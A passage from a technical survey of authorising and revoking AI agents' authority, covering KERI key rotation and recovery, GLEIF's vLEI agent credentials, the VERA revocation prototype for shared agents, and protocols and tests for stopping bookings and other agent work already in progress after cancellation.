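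4. To replace K1, the wallet adds a rotation event. It reveals K2's public key, commits to the hash of a third key, K3, and signs with K2. The old key isn't needed, so Ana can rotate even if she has lost the phone that held it.
5. The witnesses, which are servers Ana has chosen, check each event and sign a receipt for the first valid version they see at each position. The hotel gets the log from them and counts the receipts.

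The log establishes order without relying on anyone's clock. If a thief obtains K1 after Ana has rotated, he can still sign a mandate and date it Monday, but he can't anchor it before the rotation in a log that others have already copied. This works only if hotels insist on anchored mandates, because a signature from an old key doesn't by itself show when it was made.

Ana also sets how many receipts an event needs. Suppose she names four witnesses and requires three receipts. Any two groups of three witnesses have at least two in common, so if at most one witness is dishonest, two versions of an event can both get three receipts only if an honest witness signs both. Honest witnesses don't do that outside a recovery. Events can also still get three receipts if one witness is offline.

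### What a thief can do with the current key

Suppose the thief has K1 but not K2. The log might look like this:

| Position | Event | Signed with | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inception | K1 | Public key K1, hash of K2, four witnesses |
| 1 | Interaction, by Ana | K1 | Hash of the hotel mandate |
| 2 | Interaction, by the thief | K1 | Hash of his mandate for a 4,000-euro suite |
| 2, second version | Rotation, by Ana | K2 | Public key K2, hash of K3 |

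To take over the identifier, the thief would have to rotate to a key he controls. The rotation must reveal a public key whose hash matches the one in event 0, and it must be signed with the corresponding private key. He can't work out K2 from its hash, and any key he makes himself has a different hash. Ana can rotate because she has K2, and her rotation supersedes his event.

Until she does so, the thief can anchor mandates that look genuine. According to Trust over IP, witnesses that accept any event with a valid signature keep the log available but add no protection against a stolen signing key. They do add protection if each one also requires its own second proof from Ana, such as a separate login, because the thief then has to get past three of these checks as well.

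KERI's main advantage disappears if Ana keeps both keys on the same phone. A thief who gets K2 before she uses it can rotate to his own keys and appoint his own witnesses. Anyone who has seen his rotation will treat hers as the forgery, and the specification has no way to recover an ordinary identifier. Ana would have to create a new identifier and persuade her bank to attach her credential to it. A conventional certificate authority can check her passport and replace the key, which is an advantage for people who don't keep good backups.

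Ana can make this disaster less likely by committing to several next keys and requiring signatures from, say, two of three to rotate. KERI also lets her give keys fractional weights. A spare key with a weight of a quarter could stay in a bank vault and be used only when one of the main keys is missing.

### Two versions of the same event

Ana often discovers the theft when she next uses her key. On Thursday her phone tries to anchor a train mandate at position 2, and the witnesses refuse because they have already signed a different event there. A verifier can also find the conflict by comparing copies of the log. Two validly signed events at one position that differ in any way are evidence of what KERI calls duplicity. They show that someone has signed conflicting histories, but not whether it was a thief or Ana.

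By default, a party keeps the first version of an event it has seen and discards later ones. This protects against the misuse of stolen old keys. Suppose Ana rotated to K2 last year, has since rotated to K3, and someone now steals K2. The thief can write an alternative version of last year's rotation, with his own next key and witnesses. A hotel with a copy of the original log will reject it.

A hotel that has never dealt with Ana has no copy of her key history, so it has to ask others, such as watchers, KERI's term for parties that keep copies on behalf of verifiers. If the thief controls the hotel's connection and answers every query himself, the hotel sees only his version. Trust over IP considers this attack very hard once an event has had seconds to spread across a network of watchers. That is plausible for a bank that consults several watchers, but less so for a guest house whose booking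 software asks a single server.

Ana can reduce the risk further by using each rotation key only once, to sign the rotation, and introducing a different key for everyday signatures. A key that signs once and then stays offline is harder to steal than one that signs every booking.

### Which events a recovery can replace

Recovery is the exception to the first-seen rule. For an ordinary identifier, three restrictions apply:

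- A rotation may replace an interaction event, but only one that comes after the latest rotation.
- A rotation may not replace another rotation.
- An interaction event may not replace anything.

When Ana's rotation takes position 2, the log splits. Her rotation and everything after it form the trunk, the undisputed history. The thief's event and anything built on it become a disputed branch. Parties that accepted the branch keep it in their records, but those that first fetch the log after the recovery don't see it.

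The split doesn't depend on who signed what. If another of Ana's devices had accepted the thief's event and anchored her train mandate after it, that genuine mandate would also end up in the disputed branch. She would have to anchor it again on the trunk.

A hotel that receives a mandate from the disputed branch should therefore refuse it, even if it looks harmless, and ask for one anchored in the trunk, because the hotel can't tell Ana's events from the thief's. If it finds two conflicting histories and no rotation that resolves the conflict, it should put the booking on hold. The specification advises verifiers not to trust an identifier while such a conflict is unresolved.

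If the hotel has already accepted the booking, the recovery doesn't prove that accepting it was a mistake. The hotel should keep its copy of the log with the witnesses' receipts, which shows what it could see at the time. Under KERI's rules, the owner of an identifier remains responsible for what a stolen key signed and may have to answer for the harm. These rules aren't law, so a court or a card network may still put the loss on the hotel.

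The recovery rule also gives Ana a way to cheat. She could book a room, change her mind, rotate her keys, and push her own mandate into the disputed branch while claiming that a thief signed it. The log would look the same as after a real theft. For a hotel room, the saved receipts are probably enough protection. For a larger commitment, a verifier could ask Ana to anchor the mandate in a rotation event instead of an interaction event, because no later rotation can replace a rotation event. Each mandate anchored this way uses up one of her prepared keys, so this would be impractical for everyday purchases.

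### Authority that needs two logs

KERI also has delegated identifiers. Suppose Ana gives one to her travel program. The program writes its own inception event, which names Ana's identifier, and Ana anchors the hash of that event in her log. A verifier must find both the event and the anchored hash before it accepts the program's identifier. The same applies each time the program rotates its keys.

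A thief who steals all the program's keys, including the next one, still can't take over its identifier without an entry in Ana's log. If Ana approves the thief's rotation by mistake, she and the program can replace it with a later one, which isn't possible for an ordinary identifier. But they can replace only the latest delegated rotation. Once Ana has approved a second rotation by the thief, the program no longer has the key it would need to recover. Trust over IP therefore warns against automatically approving rotations that replace too many witnesses.

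A thief who has only Ana's own signing key can instead anchor the inception of a new program that he controls, making it her agent. Ana's recovery rotation moves the anchoring entry into the disputed branch, so his program loses the approval it depended on.

Different parties can also hold the signing and rotation keys. A wallet provider could hold the keys that sign Ana's mandates, while she holds the keys needed to replace them. If the provider misbehaves or goes out of business, she can transfer the signing authority to another provider without the first one's cooperation. This would suit people who don't want to manage keys every day, though Ana still has to keep the rotation keys safe for years without using them.

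### Officers and their agents: the verifiable LEI

The largest organised use of KERI is for companies. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies an organisation in financial reporting. *AGTP-LEI* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft about linking AI agents to LEIs, lists the Basel Committee and the US Securities and Exchange Commission among the bodies that rely on these codes.

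An LEI is public, so anybody can quote one. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds signed credentials that show who may act for the organisation. GLEIF qualifies issuers, which give credentials to organisations, and further credentials identify officers and other people with a defined role. The issuers' identifiers are delegated, and GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) bans video filters and avatars from the sessions in which people create and approve them.

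GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that doesn't represent the foundation's official position, proposes to extend the chain to AI agents. In its example, a chief financial officer issues a treasury agent an Agent Mandate Credential that lets it exchange currency up to a fixed limit during a stated period. The agent's identifier is delegated under the officer's log. When the agent orders a payment, it presents the chain from the company through the officer to itself. The payment provider verifies the chain and the mandate before it pays.

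The design gives the provider better evidence than a company API key would, because the chain leads to a named officer. But the working paper leaves large parts open. Nobody has defined the credential's fields or a standard way for payment providers to receive it. The working paper also doesn't settle whether an agent may pass its mandate on, and the proposed pilot excludes chains of several agents. A stable identifier also doesn't show which model is running behind it. GLEIF suggests recording the period for which each configuration of the agent had authority, but lists proving which configuration is running as an unsolved problem.

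Adoption is still modest. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists nine qualified issuers, of which one qualified in 2022, seven in 2025 and the latest, TrustAsia, on 12 October 2026. More than 3.1 million LEIs were active at the end of June, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026), but that figure is a poor measure of KERI's use because an organisation can have an LEI without a vLEI.

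Financial authorities have tested the credential. The European Banking Authority ran a pilot in 2024 and 2025, and NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* names Global vLEI as the pilot's only issuer. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a test with the Bank for International Settlements that aimed to spare small companies from proving their identity again in each country. Use by AI agents is at an earlier stage. GLEIF describes Agent-Anchor, which binds an organisation's credentials to an automated agent, as a prototype and "not a deployed product".

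### Is the machinery worth it?

Verifying a signature takes more work with KERI than with an ordinary certificate. For a certificate, software needs the certificate and some evidence that it is still valid. With KERI, it has to replay the log of keys, count witness receipts, look for conflicting versions and repeat these steps for every delegator above the signer. The specification is 185 pages long. Each additional issuer in GLEIF's proposed design adds two more logs to check. A payment provider can save copies of the logs to reduce the work, but a saved copy may be missing the latest rotation or revocation. GLEIF does not say who should decide how old a copy can be, or who bears any loss that occurs before it is updated.

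KERI also has few independent implementations, and GLEIF, the main adopter, employs the specification's editor. A bank that adopts KERI today would depend on a small group of developers. The recovery rules are intricate enough to make mistakes likely, and if many companies had implemented the standard separately, disagreements between their programs would expose them.

KERI is meant to remove trusted third parties, but it can be criticized for bringing them back as witnesses and watchers. In its defense, Ana can replace her witnesses without changing her identifier, a verifier can choose its own watchers, and neither group can forge her signature. Their task is also easier than a blockchain's, because they only have to keep one owner's events consistent, not prevent someone from spending the same money twice. This is a good defense for a bank, but a guest house would have to trust whichever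 watchers came with its booking software. The easier task also means that KERI doesn't stop an agent from using one mandate at two hotels.

KERI is more than Ana needs for her booking, because her mandate ends on Friday and her bank can give her a new credential after checking who she is. KERI makes more sense for a company whose officers sign for years and whose partners in many countries have no common authority to ask. Even a simpler system could borrow the commitment to a next key, which requires only one extra hash and somewhere safe to keep the key.

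### When the algorithm fails

All of this assumes that a thief has to steal a key. If someone finds a way to compute private keys from public ones, every key of that type is at risk at once, and no owner will notice a theft. Designs for agents often omit this case. Ramil and colleagues, for example, assume in their threat model that standard cryptography is safe.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so a hotel or bank can't tell from the statement whether the signatures on its mandates are affected. According to the companies, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the US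 standards for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that an AI model helped find a significant weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. A similar attack against a scheme in everyday use would let an attacker sign mandates as anyone whose public key they had seen.

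KERI has a partial defence, because the log contains only a hash of the next public key, K2. An attacker who can compute K1's private key from its public key can't do the same for K2, which he hasn't seen. Ana can therefore rotate to a post-quantum key. She reveals K2 to prove that she may rotate, but gives it no power to sign mandates, because the attacker can now compute its private key too.

This works only if the hash function remains secure and the witnesses record her rotation before the attacker can produce a rival one. Witnesses that use the broken algorithm also need new keys, because otherwise the attacker can forge their receipts. A hotel that first meets Ana after the break can't rely on the old signatures in her log, so it needs a copy of the log that somebody trustworthy saved earlier.

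### Signing the outstanding mandates again

Replacing an algorithm takes more than a new signature from Ana. A post-quantum signature on her mandate is of little use if an attacker can forge the bank credential that links the key to her. The work has to start at the top:

1. Issuers get new keys, and verifiers obtain the public halves through a channel that doesn't depend on the old algorithm.
2. The issuers replace the credentials of their customers, who need new keys of their own.
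3. Each agent creates a new key, which its new mandate will name.
4. Ana's wallet signs her open mandates again, working from its own records. If it signed whatever an agent presented, it could turn a forgery into a valid mandate.
5. Verifiers stop accepting the old signatures on a date that everyone knows in advance. As long as a hotel accepts both kinds, an attacker will use the weaker one.

The new mandate must also carry over the old one's history. If Ana's agent has already spent 380 euros, a new mandate for 400 euros would let it book a second room. The wallet should include the old mandate's hash in the new one, and whoever counts the spending should treat the two as one mandate.

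Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for common signatures today. The chain of three grants from Ana to the price checker would need 7,260 bytes for signatures instead of 192, which a website can handle easily. However, some phones' secure chips may not support the new algorithm, and Google's zero-knowledge system would need redesigning because it relies on ECDSA signatures.

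A short mandate, such as an AP2 mandate that lasts an hour, will expire before anyone could organise a replacement, so it is simpler to wait and have the wallet sign the next one with the new algorithm. Replacement is urgent for the long-lived credentials behind the mandates.

Records of completed purchases also need protection. If Ana disputes a booking in 2028 and anyone could have forged its signature by then, the signature proves little. The hotel can preserve its evidence by having a timestamping service sign the record's hash with a post-quantum key. It has to do this before forgery becomes possible, because a forged record could also get a later timestamp.

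## Withdrawing one grant when agents are shared: VERA

In a delegation chain, withdrawing one grant ends the authority of every agent below it, which is the wrong result when several agents share a specialist. Suppose Ana is going to Lisbon for a conference. She authorises her travel program to look for rooms and separately authorises a conference planner to do the same. Both pass the search to the same room finder, which asks the price checker for rates. The travel program then switches to a cheaper supplier and withdraws its grant to the room finder. The conference planner still needs the room finder, and Ana hasn't withdrawn either of her authorisations.

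These grants form a delegation graph, a network in which an agent can receive authority from more than one source. APS avoids the difficulty by allowing each grant only one parent. *VERA*, a research prototype that Liu, Yu and Jiang published in August 2026, allows several parents and defines which agents lose authority when one grant ends.

Databases have long faced the same question. If two PostgreSQL users have granted a third the same privilege, either can withdraw their own grant, but the third user keeps the privilege through the other one, according to PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* manual. Lane's *Fix cascading privilege revoke to notice when privileges are still held* (2012) describes a fault in how the software handled this. Withdrawing one of a user's two grants could also cancel privileges that the user had passed on, even though the user still had the right to pass them on. The fault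 dated back to version 8.0, released in 2005. An earlier fix had never worked, and Lane concluded that he must not have tested it.

### Which agents lose their authority

In Liu and colleagues' graph, each agent is a point and each grant is an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. The company running the giving agent signs the grant. The arrows never form a loop, because a repeated call counts as a new event. The graph starts from one or more roots, which verifiers already trust. In this example, Ana is the root.

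Each permission needs its own graph. If the travel program lets the room finder search and book, but the conference planner lets it only search, the travel program's withdrawal ends the room finder's authority to book and leaves its authority to search.

A path from a root to an agent is valid if every grant on it has a genuine signature and nobody has withdrawn any of them. Under the any-path policy, which VERA assumes, an agent has authority as long as at least one valid path leads to it. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a path from a root reaches in graph G. When somebody withdraws grant e, the agents that should lose their authority, called the target, are

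target(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e).

These are the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. A program can find them by tracing the graph twice, once with the grant and once without it. In the prototype, this took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

The target consists of exactly those agents whose every path used the withdrawn grant. The proof has two halves:

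- If an agent is in the target, nothing reaches it once e is gone. So it had no path that avoided e, and every path it had must have used e.
- If every path to a reachable agent used e, removing e breaks all of them. The agent was reachable before and isn't afterwards, so it is in the target.

An agent that wants to continue therefore has to show only one valid path that avoids the withdrawn grant.

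### Cancelling too much or too little

The main example in *VERA* has the same shape as Ana's trip. A is the travel program, B the conference planner, C the room finder and D the price checker:

```
root → A → C → D
root → B → C
```

If A withdraws its grant to C, C is still reachable through B, and D through C. The target is empty, so no agent should lose authority. Software that cancels everything below the withdrawn grant would cut off both C and D, which Liu and colleagues call over-revocation. The same procedure works correctly in a design like APS because no agent there has a second path.

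In their other example, company 1 runs A and C, and company 2 runs D:

```
root → A → C → D
```

Here C and D both depend on A's grant to C, so both should lose their authority when A withdraws that grant. But if company 1 cancels only what its own records contain, C stops and D continues, which is called under-revocation. This is an easy mistake because companies usually administer revocation separately. After the Drift theft, for example, Salesforce could cancel only the tokens it had issued.

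Over-revocation interrupts legitimate work, while under-revocation leaves an agent with authority it should have lost. A company with shared agents and outside partners can have both problems at once.

### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To work out the target, somebody has to keep a record of each grant. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two organisations in which agents 1 and 2 both have access. In the first, the organisation has authorised agent 1, which has authorised agent 2. In the second, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. If the organisation withdraws its grant to agent 1, agent 2 must stop in the first case but may continue in the second. A list of who has access today is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether agent 2 must stop.

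The record can be small. With 2,000 agents, there are about 4 million possible grants of one permission, so storing one bit for each takes 500 kilobytes, not counting signatures. Limiting each agent to one grantor shrinks the record further, but then the system can't keep a second grant as a fallback.

A language model shouldn't keep this record in its own notes, because ordinary software can keep it without the errors that models make. Choi and colleagues gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, 96 pairs of cases that required opposite answers, and counted a pair as right only if both answers were. With an exact record of the grants, Qwen got 94 pairs right and Gemma got 88. When the models had to update their own notes as grants came and went, Qwen got 57 and Gemma got 61, although the exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for the notes.

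### Two withdrawals at the same time

Suppose the conference is cancelled, and the travel program (A) and the conference planner (B) withdraw their grants to the room finder (C) at the same time. One server removes A's grant and finds that B's still reaches C. Another removes B's grant and finds that A's still reaches C. Each server returns an empty list of agents that lose authority, so the combined list is also empty. But with both grants removed, neither C nor D has a path to Ana.

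For a set of withdrawn grants R, the correct calculation is

target(R) = reach(G) − reach(G without R).

Handling the withdrawals in sequence also works if the second calculation starts from the graph the first one produced. Servers working in parallel might easily compare each withdrawal with the original graph, which would be a mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested how often this matters on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each. They drew 39,991 sets of two to four grants leading to shared agents. In about 21% of cases, combining the answers for individual withdrawals, each correct on its own, missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority. The worst case missed five. They chose sets that were likely to cause trouble, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. But a company is most likely to withdraw several grants at once when it closes a project or responds to a stolen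 key, and overlooking an agent at those times is risky. VERA therefore accepts a set of withdrawals as one request.

### Checking the result without a central server

Suppose a company announces that certain agents have lost their authority. Another company can check this for itself if it already has the public keys of the companies involved. According to *VERA*, it also needs:

- the signed grants
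- for each agent that has supposedly lost its authority, a complete list of the grants it has accepted, signed by the company that runs the agent
- a signed roster of all agents that had authority for this permission
- a revocation log in which the company behind each withdrawn grant has signed the withdrawal.

The verifier divides the roster into agents that kept their authority and agents that lost it, and every agent must be in exactly one group. For each agent that kept its authority, the verifier checks one valid path. For each agent that lost it, the verifier checks that every incoming grant that nobody has withdrawn comes from another agent that lost its authority.

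These checks are enough because any valid path to an agent in the losing group would have to start at a root, which is outside the group, and enter the group through a grant still in force. The complete lists show no such grant.

The lists of accepted grants also prevent one kind of fraud. Suppose the travel program's operator wants to remove the room finder from the conference planner's work. The operator withdraws its own grant and omits the planner's grant from the evidence, so the room finder appears to have no grant left. But the room finder's operator has signed a list containing both grants, so the verifier detects that one is missing. The prototype rejected all 40 attempts at this fraud. The roster prevents a similar fraud, in which somebody leaves an agent out of both groups.

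Each checkpoint in the revocation log contains the number of entries, a hash of the history and the hash of the previous checkpoint. A verifier that has already processed twelve withdrawals will reject a log with only eleven, but a verifier with no earlier copy of the log can't detect that the one it receives is out of date.

"Without a central server" applies only during checking. Somebody still has to know every agent in the graph and sign the roster. A group of companies with a standing contract can appoint a body to do this, but Ana's agents and a hotel they have just found have no such body. For one booking under the any-path policy, though, the hotel doesn't need the full calculation. The room finder can present a single path from Ana, and the hotel can check the signature and current status of each grant on it. The full calculation is for companies that have to find and shut off every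 agent affected by a withdrawal.

The proof also reveals a good deal about who works with whom. It is 65% to 69% as large as the full signed graph, so it hides only about a third of the data from the verifier. Checking it took 46 milliseconds with 200 agents and 464 milliseconds with 2,000, most of it spent on signatures. That is acceptable because the verifier checks the proof once for each new set of withdrawals rather than for each booking.

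### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. This produced 500 traces containing 2,000 signed grants. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. In 8, agents of different companies shared a specialist.

They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single grants. VERA gave the right result in all of them, compared with 35.7% for cancelling everything below the grant and 49.0% for cancelling within one company. In 320 selected withdrawals where the agent had another grantor, VERA always preserved the agent, and cancelling everything below the grant never did. Cancelling within one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed a company boundary.

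VERA was guaranteed a perfect score because its own target defined the right answer. The simpler methods' failures are more informative, but they provide less evidence than the totals suggest because each combination ran 20 times in the same way. The 1,960 withdrawals include only 98 different ones, and the 320 shared-agent cases only 16. Liu and colleagues account for this by treating the 25 combinations as their sample. On that basis, cancelling everything below a grant removes too much for an average of 47% of grants (95% confidence interval: 29% to 65%).

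In simulated graphs, over-revocation grew with graph size. Cancelling everything below a grant cut off an average of 5.9 agents too many in the sparser graphs of 100 agents, and 79.7 too many in the denser graphs of 2,000. The simulation can't show how common shared agents are, because its graphs were designed to contain many of them.

Better evidence on that point comes from 47 graphs that Liu and colleagues extracted from 28 open-source LangGraph applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step could follow any of several others. This suggests that sharing is common in real software, although the graphs show the order in which steps run, which isn't quite the same as who authorised whom.

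None of these tests used a company's real withdrawals. In all of them, news of each withdrawal had already arrived, so they don't measure the exposure window that publication and caching create. VERA also doesn't solve the problem of a dishonest operator who signs contradictory statements, such as one list of accepted grants for the hotel and a different one for the bank.

### When one approval is not enough

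Some permissions require several people to agree. Ibrahim and Li call this group delegation and give the example of a grant that is valid only if a certain number of principals approve it. Under an all-paths policy, everyone must approve. Suppose Ana's employer lets an agent book business travel only if both her manager and the finance department have approved it. If the manager withdraws approval, the agent must stop, but VERA would still find the path through finance and let the agent continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different target.

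One method can cover all of these policies. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list the smallest sets of authorities that are sufficient for a piece of work. When somebody withdraws, the system strikes out every set that includes them, and the work may continue only if a set remains. If Ben withdraws, the result depends on the policy:

| Policy | Sufficient sets | What remains without Ben |
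|---|---|---|
| Any one of Ana and Ben | {Ana}, {Ben} | {Ana}, so the work may continue |
| Both Ana and Ben | {Ana, Ben} | Nothing, so the work must stop |
| Two of Ana, Ben and Clara | {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Clara}, {Ben, Clara} | {Ana, Clara}, so the work may continue |

Zhu and Wang add a condition that VERA lacks. The system must record which set each piece of work relies on, and the work must switch explicitly to a surviving set, with a fresh authorisation check and no change to the task. Otherwise the room finder could complete a booking that Ben has withdrawn, only because it still works for Ana. VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but not what should happen to the tasks they have already sent out.

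### When the agent has misbehaved

Suppose the travel program withdrew its grant because it caught the room finder selling Ana's travel dates to advertisers. Under the any-path policy, the room finder keeps working for the conference planner, which gives it the same dates. Ana probably wouldn't want this outcome, even though the calculation is correct.

In older database research, the effect of a withdrawal depends on the reason for it. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) gives the example of an employee who loses a permission because he moves to another post. The colleagues to whom he passed it on should keep theirs, but if he abused the permission, it makes sense to remove theirs too. In the report, a weak revocation leaves grants from other people in place, while a strong one also removes grants from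 people whose own authority depends on the person revoking.

Strong revocation wouldn't help the travel program, because the conference planner got its authority from Ana directly. Ana could use it, since every path starts with her. The travel program should therefore tell her why it withdrew its grant.

Web certificates show the risk of letting one surviving path suffice. A certificate authority can vouch for another by signing its certificate, which is called cross-signing. In 2016, browser makers began to distrust the authorities WoSign and StartCom after violations that included backdated certificates. Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld (2020), in *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*, found that another authority, Certinomis, cross-signed a StartCom certificate in April 2017. This let StartCom issue trusted certificates again for about six months, until browser makers noticed and revoked the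 cross-signature. Only 11 certificates in the study's data were affected. After attackers broke into the authority DigiNotar in 2011, an older cross-signature left some software at risk of accepting its certificates for up to two more years.

There is also a good argument for leaving the other path alone. The conference planner independently chose to use the room finder, and the travel program's accusation may be wrong or self-interested, for instance if a rival room finder pays the program a commission. If any grantor could end an agent's authority everywhere, companies could use false accusations to put competitors out of work.

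One surviving path should be enough when the reason for withdrawal concerns only the relationship between the two agents, such as a change of supplier. If the reason concerns the agent itself, the accusation should at least suspend its authority to book or receive personal data, even if another path survives, until Ana or the conference planner confirms that it may continue. A false accusation would then cause a delay rather than permanent exclusion. If someone has stolen the room finder's key, everyone should stop accepting the key, whoever granted authority to it. Google did this with DigiNotar, as Hiller and colleagues describe, by blocking its public key in Chrome, which also ruled out any future cross-signature.

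Verifiers can follow such a policy only if they know the reason for a revocation. In the model Liu and colleagues use, an entry in the revocation log consists of a grant and a time. Assay's revocation events also include a reason. From VERA's log alone, the conference planner would learn that the travel program had stopped using the room finder, but not that the room finder had sold Ana's dates.

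## Stopping work already in progress and quarantining a disputed branch

*VERA* identifies the agents that lose their authority, but they may already have sent requests that can be carried out without it. Suppose the room finder finds Ana a room for 280 euros. It gets the hotel to hold the room for 30 minutes, then sends a request to confirm it. The hotel checks the room finder's token and queues the request. Ana then changes her mind. The room finder acknowledges the cancellation and shuts down, and the issuer revokes its token. Ten minutes later, the hotel's software takes the request from the queue and confirms the room.

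Everything Ana could see suggested that the work had stopped. Zhu and Wang build their protocol around a similar case, in which the controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but a queued message then turns a reservation into a final commitment.

### Cancelling a task and revoking authority

Ana can cancel a task by asking the program to stop it, and she can revoke the permission behind it. She needs to do both, but even then the task may go ahead. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent treat cancellation as a request, because a remote service may already have passed the point where it could stop. Revocation works only if someone checks the permission again, which this hotel did not do.

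| What Ana observes | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | A helper or a queued message completes the booking |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts this token | Work that the hotel accepted earlier goes ahead |
| The program exits | One process has ended | Tasks on other machines continue |
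| The queue is empty | No message is waiting there | Software that has already taken a message acts on it |

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks using small programs without a language model. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, this happened even without a separate thread.

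Timeouts did not always stop the action. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the action went through after the caller had seen a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete. LlamaIndex Workflows stopped in time, and OpenAI's Agents SDK did not allow its timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. This restriction is inconvenient for developers, but it is better than a timeout that doesn't stop the action.

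Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, produced similar failures in widely used server software. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, he paused a request after its permission check, withdrew the permission and let the request continue. Kubernetes stored the new object in all 30 trials. Kafka, which passes messages between programs, reported that it had deleted a permission but still wrote a message that depended on it in all 10 trials. Waiting until every server had applied the deletion didn't prevent this, because a request that had already passed its check could still go through. In NATS, another messaging system, he emptied a queue until the counters showed nothing stored or pending, but a message that NATS had already handed to an application still took effect in all 30 trials. He forced the timing that causes these failures, so the trials show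 that they can happen but not how often they do.

Checking the permission again just before the final step reduced the Kubernetes failures from 30 to none, though a small gap remains between the check and the storage. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro added a gate that refuses new uses of a revoked permission and reports success only when earlier requests have finished. No late message got through in 10 trials, and requests that didn't depend on the revoked permission continued. The full version reduced throughput by 15% to 19%. A hotel could easily tolerate that slowdown, and for a single booking it needs only the repeated check before the final step. If the hotel had checked Ana's mandate again before confirming the room, it would have found the withdrawal, provided its copy of the status list was recent enough.

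### Cutting off one source of authority

Ana's withdrawal may affect several services with messages travelling between them, and she may want to know when the last one has stopped. Zhu and Wang's protocol, a research prototype from September 2026, aims to certify that no registered service can still make a booking, payment or other protected commitment on the authority she withdrew. They call this root-scoped authorization quiescence. Ana is the root here, so agents that work for somebody else may carry on.

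1. A ledger retires the current version of Ana's grant, which Zhu and Wang call the cut. In the same step, it fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already sent on her authority. From then on, no agent can obtain or pass on new authority under that version. The cut doesn't stop the booking in the hotel's queue.
2. Each service that can make an action final verifies the cut and installs a barrier. After that, it refuses anything that relies on the retired version.
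3. Each service accounts for the messages it sent or received. Every message has its own identifier and needs exactly one recorded outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier turned it away, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
4. Work that has another valid source of authority may move to that source.
5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one answer.

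If the hotel confirms the room after the cut but before it installs the barrier, the booking stands, and the hotel must issue a receipt for it. The order of entries in the hotel's own log determines whether the confirmation or the barrier came first, so the hotel's clock doesn't have to match the ledger's.

The verifier has to account for messages because two services can both be idle while a message is in transit between them. The room finder's server can correctly report that it has nothing left to send while the hotel correctly reports that it has received nothing. The verifier matches message identifiers instead of comparing totals, because a duplicate of one message could hide the loss of another.

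Suppose the room finder is also booking a meeting room that either Ana or Ben may authorise, and has so far relied on Ana's grant. After a fresh check, it can switch to Ben's grant in a single step. The receipt for the switch works once and covers only this meeting room, so the room finder can't use it to book a larger one at Ben's expense. A helper working on the same booking needs its own receipt unless the first switch explicitly covered it.

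### Stopped, not stopped, or impossible to tell

The verifier gives one of three answers. "Quiescent" means that every listed service has installed its barrier and that all pending work and messages have a recorded outcome. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still open, such as the booking in the queue, even if other reports are missing. "Indeterminate" means that it has found no open item but lacks the evidence to rule one out.

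A timeout doesn't justify changing either of the other answers to "quiescent". Suppose the hotel's server doesn't respond. It may have nothing pending, or it may have a delayed task that will confirm the room tonight. The verifier can't tell which from outside, so if it declares success after a timeout, it will sometimes be wrong, however long the timeout is.

If the hotel's system enforces the deadline by refusing to confirm any booking after the mandate expires on Friday, and its clock is reliable, the expiry counts as evidence that booking has stopped, but merely hearing nothing by Friday does not.

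If the hotel never responds, Ana may never get a certificate. She can call the hotel or ask her bank to block the payment, but the status stays "indeterminate" until somebody supplies the missing evidence. This is frustrating, but a false "stopped" would be worse because she might then book a second room.

Even with a certificate, Ana may still have a booking, because the hotel may have confirmed the room just before its barrier went up. She then has a receipt and has to cancel under the hotel's normal terms. Zhu and Wang treat reversing a completed action as a separate task that needs its own authorisation.

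### Seventeen cases on one machine

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 short cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. The most useful comparison involves an action that a worker program had scheduled before anyone intervened:

| Intervention | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action went through in both |
| Cancellation and cut, no barrier | 1 | The late action went through |
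| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 2 | The service refused the late action in both |

The barrier also held after a restart, and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message send to after the cut, and recalculated the hashes so that the records still looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

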